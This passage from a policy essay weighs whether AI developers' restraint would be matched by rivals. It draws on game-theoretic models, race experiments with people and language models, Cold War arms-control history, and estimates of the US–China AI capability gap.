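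At a hazard of 1.2, a leader does better by slowing down even if it is sure its rival will race regardless. The safe period before the rival catches up is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up. The theorem therefore rules out every firm racing from every position.

Even at this hazard, a firm does not always do better by slowing down. If the two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other gains no safety by holding back, because the racing firm goes above the line anyway. Holding back is worth 0.238 in that case, compared with 0.313 for racing. The futility form of the argument is then correct, however high the hazard.

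### Why a firm that slows alone still loses

The middle region matters most for the rival-conduct argument. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate it with a hazard that starts at zero and rises with distance above the safety line, giving an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the safety line at a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader paces, the rival closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, an outcome worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. These values match the middle row of the table because the slowdown carries no risk under either pattern of hazard.

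If the rival instead starts to pace when it catches up, the leader's slowdown is worth 0.370. Slowing down loses against a rival that will never stop, but that does not make a race inevitable. If each firm expects the other to pace, both do better than in a race, and neither gains by ceasing to pace.

In the equilibrium that leads to pacing, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, just as it would if it were never going to slow down. A follower's speed is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse to slow down once it catches up, although politicians often treat Chinese efforts to catch up as evidence of this.

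In this model, a leader with a small lead doesn't need much confidence in its rival to justify slowing down. At a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.1 should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will join in after catching up. The required chance rises to 48% with a lead of 0.2, and with a lead above about 0.29 the leader would race even if it were certain that the rival would join in. This is because a leader that is further ahead must wait longer for the rival to catch up, and it loses ground while it waits. The result is a problem for advocates of restraint who hope that a comfortable American lead would make a slowdown easier. The leader has to let its rival draw level before restraint becomes mutual, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it could use its lead for safety and still win.

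### The threat of renewed racing

Suppose both firms are on the line and have agreed to pace. A strategy that game theorists call a *grim trigger* can keep them pacing. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever after either one departs. A firm that breaks the agreement sets off a race, which is worth less to it than pacing whenever the hazard is above the lower cutoff.

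A threat deters only if the other side believes it. In the middle region the threat to race is credible, since racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Above the upper cutoff a firm might not want to carry out the threat, but the threat isn't needed there, because each firm would pace even if its rival never retaliated.

This reverses part of the rival-conduct argument. A rival that is ready to race endangers a firm that slows down unconditionally, but when both have slowed down, the rival's readiness to race makes cheating unprofitable. Premise 2 also fails, because the rival's pace depends on ours.

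However, retaliation has to come soon enough to deter cheating, and companies don't publish everything they build. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A company that cheats can race throughout this lag while its rival still paces. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the cheat has a permanent lead.

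With a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4*L*), where *L* is the lag. Pacing survives as long as this is no more than 0.400, so the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time. A firm that cheats for exactly that long builds a lead of 0.30, and its profits are then about 36% higher than they would be if its rival were level. The tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard:

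| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **0.5 or less** | None |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1.0 or more** | Any |

The model's time units have no fixed length. If one unit is ten years, firms discount profits at 30% a year, a race carries a hazard of 9% a year, and the longest tolerable lag in the 0.9 case is about six years. If everything happens ten times as fast, that lag is about seven months. Nobody has measured α or β for AI companies, so regulators can't use the model to work out how quickly they would have to detect cheating. It does show that firms less worried about disaster need to be able to see more of each other's work.

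The lag result also depends on the assumption that a hidden model has no effect until its developer deploys it. A lab that uses its unreleased models to speed up its own research would build a lead faster than the formula allows, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could shorten the lag by letting an independent group that tests AI models, such as METR, track its internal progress.

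Transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee that firms will choose it. With any lag, two firms that start level can still end up racing, because racing is each firm's best choice if it expects the other to race.

### A rival that may never stop

Advocates of racing often doubt that the rival is the kind of actor that would respond to incentives in this way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that doubt in *Racing to Ruin*, using a different model in which each firm develops at full speed until it stops permanently. A firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built, though its rival can erode them. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it, so the danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

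If each firm can see exactly what the other is doing and knows the other is rational, both will eventually stop unless the extra profits from further development always outweigh the risk. Otherwise, they reach a point where each would want to stop if the other had stopped for good, perhaps because another month of work would add 2% to its future profits but carry a 3% chance of disaster. Either firm can then stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms, because the last one still developing would stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on.

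The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a credible commitment to go slower also restrains rivals and can leave every company better off.

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped weaken this restraint. The firm that stops first may lose a lot of business while its rival carries on unaware, so each firm waits for the other. When news travels very slowly, both may race until a disaster occurs. When it travels fast enough, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms eventually stop, but go further than they would with perfect observation, by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

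They then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. If trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. This strongly supports the practical force of premise 1, because firms can race to disaster when each merely thinks the other is probably unstoppable.

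Faster detection can also make restraint less likely. It encourages a firm to stop first, because the rival will quickly see that it has stopped, but it also reduces what the firm loses by waiting to see whether the rival stops first. With moderate trust, a small improvement in detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and a larger improvement can restore it.

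### What defenders of the argument would contest

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has only two players, while several American and Chinese companies work near the frontier. More players mean more chances for restraint to break down. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping to a slowdown, the chance that all five do is 59%. But only developers that can soon get above the safety line need to take part, since a distant follower adds no risk in this model.

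*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs competing for a commercial prize that an early lab is more likely to win. In its main scenario, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure meant as the top of a range. A rule that slows all three labs almost to a halt reduces this to 6%. If only one lab slows down that much, its rivals cut the share of computing power they put into research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

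That supports companies that say they can't solve the problem alone, but it also contradicts any claim that their restraint would achieve nothing. However, a small slowdown by one lab in this model can make the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what each surviving lab keeps anyway. The 27% measures unconditional restraint, because each lab chooses a constant level of research for the whole period and so can't slow down on condition that the others do, or punish one that cheats.

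Defenders could also object that nobody knows where the safety line is. Its position greatly affects what the firms do in the model. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other and more than about 0.06 above the line never go back to pacing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. According to this model, someone who thinks frontier models are already far beyond what anyone can make safe should expect a race unless the hazard is much higher.

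Firms may also disagree about the hazard. A firm that estimates it at 0.3 values joint pacing at 0.400 and racing at 0.435, so it would refuse a slowdown even with a partner it trusted completely. A more worried rival that estimates the hazard at 0.9 would then have to race too. Here, evidence about the danger would encourage restraint more than better monitoring would.

The model treats the speed of safety progress as fixed, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies decide how much to spend on safety. If money and talent can raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a leader facing a hazard of 0.9 would slow down even if its rival did not. Advocates of racing would expect a slowdown to lower *g* if safety researchers need the newest models to work on. If it cut *g* to 0.2, the cutoffs would rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and pacing would be worth only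 slightly more than racing at a hazard of 0.9. If safety made almost no progress, the lower cutoff would be close to 1.0 and the firms would race. The model therefore supports a slowdown that leaves time for productive safety work more than an open-ended halt in which little is learned.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though states differ from firms. A government should care about its citizens' lives as well as lost income, which favors pacing. But it may also fear domination by its rival far more than a company fears losing market share, which works against pacing.

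The strongest objection from defenders of the argument is that the model has no decisive prize. Even when rivalry is fierce, a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can still retaliate. Fiercer rivalry in the model even makes joint restraint more attractive. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because most of what each firm gains by racing then comes at the other's expense. But if a few months of secret work could give a country permanent superiority, the threat to start racing again might come too late.

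### When a lead can be decisive

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two states that have paused AI development, either of which can secretly restart. In the main example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one restarts and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states would race.

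Monitoring can deter a breakout. If the other state discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own program, and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would give that state only 0.6. A state that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it isn't. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, cheating is on average no better than the 2.5 from compliance. So a pause can hold without near-certain detection, even when a breakout would be decisive. A cautious government may still find a 32% chance of discovery too low, since any state that did break out would have a 68% chance of success.

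The time available to respond to a breakout shrinks during the pause. In Gan's example the follower is six months behind, but it needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, because it can no longer learn from the leader's new work. Computing power keeps growing while both sides wait, so a secret program that starts later advances faster. After a year of compliance the follower needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Both sides then need more monitoring to deter a breakout, and eventually the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. In the main example this happens after about 19 months. The agreement holds for about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if it costs twice as much.

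Near equals have even less time for an agreement. If two states have the same capability and computing power and a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement can begin at the main example's monitoring cost. If a decisive lead is 12 months, an agreement can last about a year. All these dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. But they narrow the disagreement between advocates of racing and advocates of a pause to how large a lead would have to be to be decisive, and how quickly the other side would notice someone building one.

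The danger of a race can also weaken the threat that supports restraint. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe from a race at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months of safety research during a pause, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement can then hold only until about month 10. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high hazard does not weaken restraint in this way, because a firm that runs ahead is as exposed to the disaster as its rival and gains no decisive advantage.

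A leader can also reward its rival for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, since each side loses something by leaving. But when being ahead brings large rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides falls within a certain range.

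## Whether rivals respond to restraint: experiments and past cases

In the models of mutual restraint, a developer that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too. This can't happen if Premise 2 of the rival-conduct argument is true, because under that premise the rival's pace does not depend on ours. The models can't settle the matter, since their results follow from assumptions about how the players reason. Experiments at least show how people behave in a small race. Past cases show what several governments did when a rival held back, or when they wrongly believed that it was advancing quickly.

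### A race between paid strangers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such a race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company, and in every round the two rivals chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took the company one step forward and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points in the round itself. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

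Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

The first four columns of figures show what a player would earn on average if each player had to stick to one move throughout. The last column shows how often the participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

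| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum setback risk of 10%, the players have no collective-action problem, because both earn slightly more by racing. At 60% and 90%, this simplified version is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other. But the real participants could mix Safe and Unsafe moves. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90%. This may explain why more than half of all choices were Unsafe even at the highest risk.

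Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a participant's taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% version after seeing that people did not behave as their original model had predicted.

The finding about rivals comes from an exploratory analysis, a search for patterns after the planned tests had found nothing. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. The coefficient was 0.64, or 0.61 when the regression also controlled for the player's own first move. If a player who had just played Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe, that chance would be about 65% after the opponent played Unsafe.

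The same figure counts against premise 2, since it also means that players were more careful after a careful move by their opponent. However, the effect was much weaker in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance. The coefficient there was 0.28, which turns an even chance into 57%, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the larger effect may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than reactions to the last move. Domingos and Han also warn against reading their coefficients as cause and effect, because every move depends on the whole history of the game. A cleaner test would match people with a computer that switches to Safe at random moments.

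The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead only when both had just played Safe, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates suggest that those behind took fewer risks than those ahead. This is weak support for the idea that whoever is in second place will gamble to catch up.

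An experiment like this can cast doubt on a sweeping claim, such as that competitors never respond to each other's caution, but it can't measure how strongly a company or a government would respond. Participants saw their rival's move as soon as each round ended, whereas a lab can hide a training run for months. They also decided alone and within two minutes, with no investors or voters to answer to. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Participants therefore lacked the main reason real developers would have for wanting a rival to slow down, which is that the rival's carelessness could kill them.

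### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human players.

The models also differed in whether they responded to the other side. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each next move and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The opponent's previous move accounted for 48% of the total for humans, 51% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 43%, but its moves depended on the maximum risk rather than on what its opponent did. It played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it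 was high. Its opponent was a copy of itself and did the same, so the two appeared to be matching each other.

These results are better evidence of how prompts affect models than of how rivals behave. Describing a company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A government that used language models to simulate a rival's response to a slowdown could get almost any answer, depending on which model it chose and how it described the rival.

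### Role-playing the race

Games with human teams come closer to real politics, though under much less controlled conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Teams negotiate, choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep their moves secret.

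Much in the results supports the rival-conduct argument. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources chose to cheat. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

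But because no team delayed, the sessions can't show how a rival would have responded if one had. In quite a few games, though, the side in second place responded to the leader's racing by attacking it to stop it from finishing, sometimes by hacking and sometimes by military force. The rival's conduct in those games depended heavily on the leader's, which contradicts premise 2.

The game's design may also have encouraged cheating. Each session has a final turn, so a team that cheats late escapes the retaliation that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The three facilitators designed the game, ruled on the outcome of the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They still think the best outcomes come from building trust over years and then agreeing on treaties with strong verification.

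### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton urged the US government to speed up its work on an atomic bomb. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He reasoned that German physicists were as capable as American ones and had probably seen the same possibilities.

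He was right about the physicists but wrong about the bomb. Around the time the United States moved from research to production, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war. They kept a modest reactor research program and thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed either.

The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the British were probably right but that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In February Secretary of War Henry Stimson was still telling members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November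 Allied investigators who had followed the troops into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He doubted early on that Germany could build one first, but Underwood (2009) writes in *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he not tell his colleagues why.

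In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat asks why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave as well. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. The project's leaders may have stopped thinking mainly about Germany much earlier. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that officials had discussed Germany as the first target and apparently rejected it by May 1943, without the scientists' knowledge.

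The original fear was reasonable. Until 1942 the two countries were in similar positions, and a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified a great deal. But no evidence could meet Groves's standard of proof while the war lasted, because an intelligence service could always have missed a secret laboratory.

The German case supports premise 2, because Germany's decision to drop out had nothing to do with American restraint, so its pace was independent of America's. But premise 1 failed, because Germany had dropped out. Meanwhile, the American project greatly helped another rival. Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

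### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and within weeks it launched the first satellite. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that the country had organized mass production of these missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), a history that the CIA released in 2011, reports that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. The table compares the number of Soviet launchers American intelligence projected in February 1960 with the number later analysis found.

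| | Actual | Most agencies' projection | Air Force's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts knew the Soviets were testing a working missile and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the missile was huge and could not be kept fueled for long, so the Soviet leaders built four launchers and waited for a better model.

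Some evidence available at the time suggested this. By April 1960 an intelligence panel had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large program might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but could not explain why they saw no sign of them. The Air Force concluded that the United States was failing to spot the missiles, much as Groves had argued about German laboratories. Four months later it raised its projection for mid-1963 to 700.

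American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Even with this better information, agencies' estimates of the Soviet force in mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a September 1961 memorandum that the State Department has since published. Later that month a new estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and put it at about 50.

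Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in January 1961, later recalled telling reporters that there was a missile gap, but in America's favor. He insists in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith. It may have, but its errors all favored a larger Air Force.

The Kennedy administration built up its missile forces anyway. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said the United States had insured itself against what the Soviets could have built, and that with better information it would not have needed such a large arsenal. He blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's preparations set off the other's. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. McNamara's account suggests that the American buildup helped cause this growth. People who had believed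 in the gap could say they had only been early, and Penkovsky had warned that many missiles would come eventually. The missile counts alone can't show how many the Soviets would have built if the United States had built fewer.

### The pause in nuclear testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, with no treaty or inspections in place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department thought the pause delayed new weapons and endangered the United States, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Critics also suspected that the Soviets were testing secretly underground.

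The suspicion was wrong. The list of Soviet nuclear tests that Russia published after the Cold War has none between early November 1958 and the end of August 1961. The Soviet Union matched American restraint for almost three years without any means of enforcement.

The Soviet Union then broke the pause with very little warning. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists about the decision in July 1961, while the talks in Geneva were still going on. Testing began on 1 September, and the Soviets carried out more than 50 tests that year, including one of about 50 megatons. President Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume on 5 September, and the first took place within two weeks. The United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

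Supporters of the rival-conduct argument can fairly take the Soviet breakout as a warning, since the side that planned it chose its moment and had its bombs ready. However, the United States had also been preparing. Three weeks before the Soviet tests, the White House requested a standby plan to resume testing, according to the State Department's list of documents for August 1961. That preparation is probably one reason the United States responded so quickly. The breakout also did not give Moscow a decisive advantage, since the United States remained well ahead in weapons it could deliver.

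The breakdown had several causes, and American restraint was not obviously among them. France, an American ally, had begun testing in February 1960, and the Soviets had complained about it. In August 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin. The negotiations had also stalled over inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviets feared that inspectors might expose how far they had exaggerated their nuclear forces. The bluff behind the missile gap therefore also hindered an agreement that might have replaced the pause.

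The return to testing spread fallout and alarmed the public, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits that alarm with forcing the governments back to negotiations. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They did not ban underground tests, which were harder to detect. These became routine, and some leaked radioactive gas across borders. Documents described by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments had a tacit understanding not to criticize each other in public over these possible breaches of the treaty.

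### The Soviet biological weapons program

The fourth case is the worst for advocates of restraint. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. The Soviet Union then joined the United States and many other countries in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The convention banned developing or possessing biological weapons but provided for no inspections.

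The Soviet leadership signed the treaty and then expanded its program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Biopreparat and the military laboratories came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The American hope that a rival with nuclear weapons would see little point in cheating proved wrong.

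The outside world had one strong hint of the program in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The West learned the true scale of the program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, after it had run in breach of the treaty for about 17 years.

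Premises 1 and 2 held, since the rival continued and American restraint did not slow it down. Premise 5 also looked strong, because a treaty existed and did not stop the Soviet program. None of this shows that Nixon was wrong to stop. His advisers thought biological weapons added little to what nuclear weapons already did, so the United States gave up a capability it did not need. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet program never gave Moscow an advantage it could use. An American program would have added its own risk of accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk, and there is no particular reason to think it would have made the Soviets stop. The outcome would look very different for a technology that could give a secret program a decisive lead.

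### The security dilemma

In two of these cases a government greatly overestimated its rival. In another the rival matched a pause and then suddenly broke it, and in the last the rival cheated on a vast scale from the beginning. Nobody can calculate the odds that a rival will restrain itself from these cases, because they are famous for something going wrong, all come from a few decades of war and near-war, and three involve the same rival. A different selection could include the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Judging which of these past rivals China resembles requires evidence about China itself.

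They do suggest asking *why* a rival continues. The political scientist Robert Jervis supplied the standard framework in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that wants only to be safe builds up its forces. Its neighbor can't be sure of its intentions and feels less safe, so the neighbor builds up too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both may end up in more danger than before, although neither wanted to attack.

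Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. It is worst when attackers have the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike, because waiting is then dangerous and a state cannot show that it means no harm.

Frontier AI may be close to that worst case. The same model can find software flaws for people who repair them and people who exploit them, and a data center looks the same from above whatever its owner intends. It is less clear whether the attacker has the advantage. The attacker would have it if a lead of a few months could become permanent. If rivals can catch up or protect themselves, a government can safely wait to see what the other side does.

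The security dilemma explains how making the rival-conduct argument can make it true. Take the assurance game described earlier, in which a side should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. Suppose each side puts that chance at 50%, so both hold back and get 5 each. A senior official on one side then announces that a pause is impossible because the other side will never stop. The other side takes this as a statement of intent and lowers its estimate to 30%, which is below the threshold, so it continues. The official can then cite its conduct as proof. Both sides now get 1 instead of 5, though neither side's preferences have changed.

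This can happen only if the rival is undecided and pays attention. In a prisoner's dilemma the announcement would make no difference, because both sides would continue anyway. It would also have made no difference to the German authorities in 1942, who had already decided for their own reasons.

Jervis recognized that the opposite mistake is also possible. In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he contrasted the spiral of mutual fear with a situation in which the rival really is aggressive and treats restraint as weakness. A policy that calms a frightened rival may encourage an aggressive one. American intelligence was split along these lines in 1960. The Air Force thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, while most other agencies thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed certain. Both views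 were consistent with the same handful of test launches.

A rival can also be both frightened and deceitful. Ken Alibek, formerly second in command at Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet leadership had told its scientists that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. The Soviet program was thus justified partly by the argument that a rival would not restrain itself. The American renunciation in 1969 did not change this, because Soviet officials assumed that it was a lie. Alibek wrote that he changed his mind when he visited the American sites in December 1991 and found that the program had ended.

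## How much of the US lead a restriction would cost

Premise 3, that the restriction would lose the US a lead that matters, is the easiest of the five to measure, because Chinese companies release most of their best AI models to the public and outsiders can test them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If he is right about the size of the lead, the case against a restriction depends on how many of those months the US would lose because of it.

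### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines each model's scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap on a given day as the time since the best US model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the gap was then 14 months. Since 2023, the gap has averaged seven months and has never been less than four.

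The size of the measured lead depends on what counts as catching up. In 2026 Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. The open-weight models were four months behind on average if a 5% chance of being better counted as a match, and six months behind if they had to score higher outright. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the frontier advanced 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

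The same gap can look trivial as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top US model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6%, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But 8 points on Epoch AI's index is also only about 5% of the top US model's score of 154 at the end of 2025, and the zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. Premise 3 is about time, so months are the better unit.

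Public release dates probably make the US lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, therefore adds about two months to the gap, which would make it about nine months. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders could not include those models in a comparison with China.

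### What 16 times the compute is worth

In December 2026 ChinaTalk asked what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It took the seven-month gap from Epoch AI and most of its other figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute started with computing power, or *compute*. The top US labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. It estimated that this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past.

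The measured gap is only about half that. The institute attributes this to *distillation*, in which a lab sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. The institute estimates that distillation makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months.

A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so each doubling adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months to the lead. Distillation therefore helps the Chinese labs as much as two doublings of compute, or four times as many chips. If the United States gave up half its compute, its advantage would fall to eightfold and its lead from compute alone would shrink by 3.25 months, to 9.75 months.

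This doesn't yet count what China would lose by having less to copy. The table shows two ways of including it.

| US compute kept | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead left if copying always wins back 6.5 months | Lead left if copying always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 16× | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| **90%** | 14.4× | 12.5 months | 6.0 months | 6.3 months |
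| **Half** | 8× | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| **A quarter** | 4× | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

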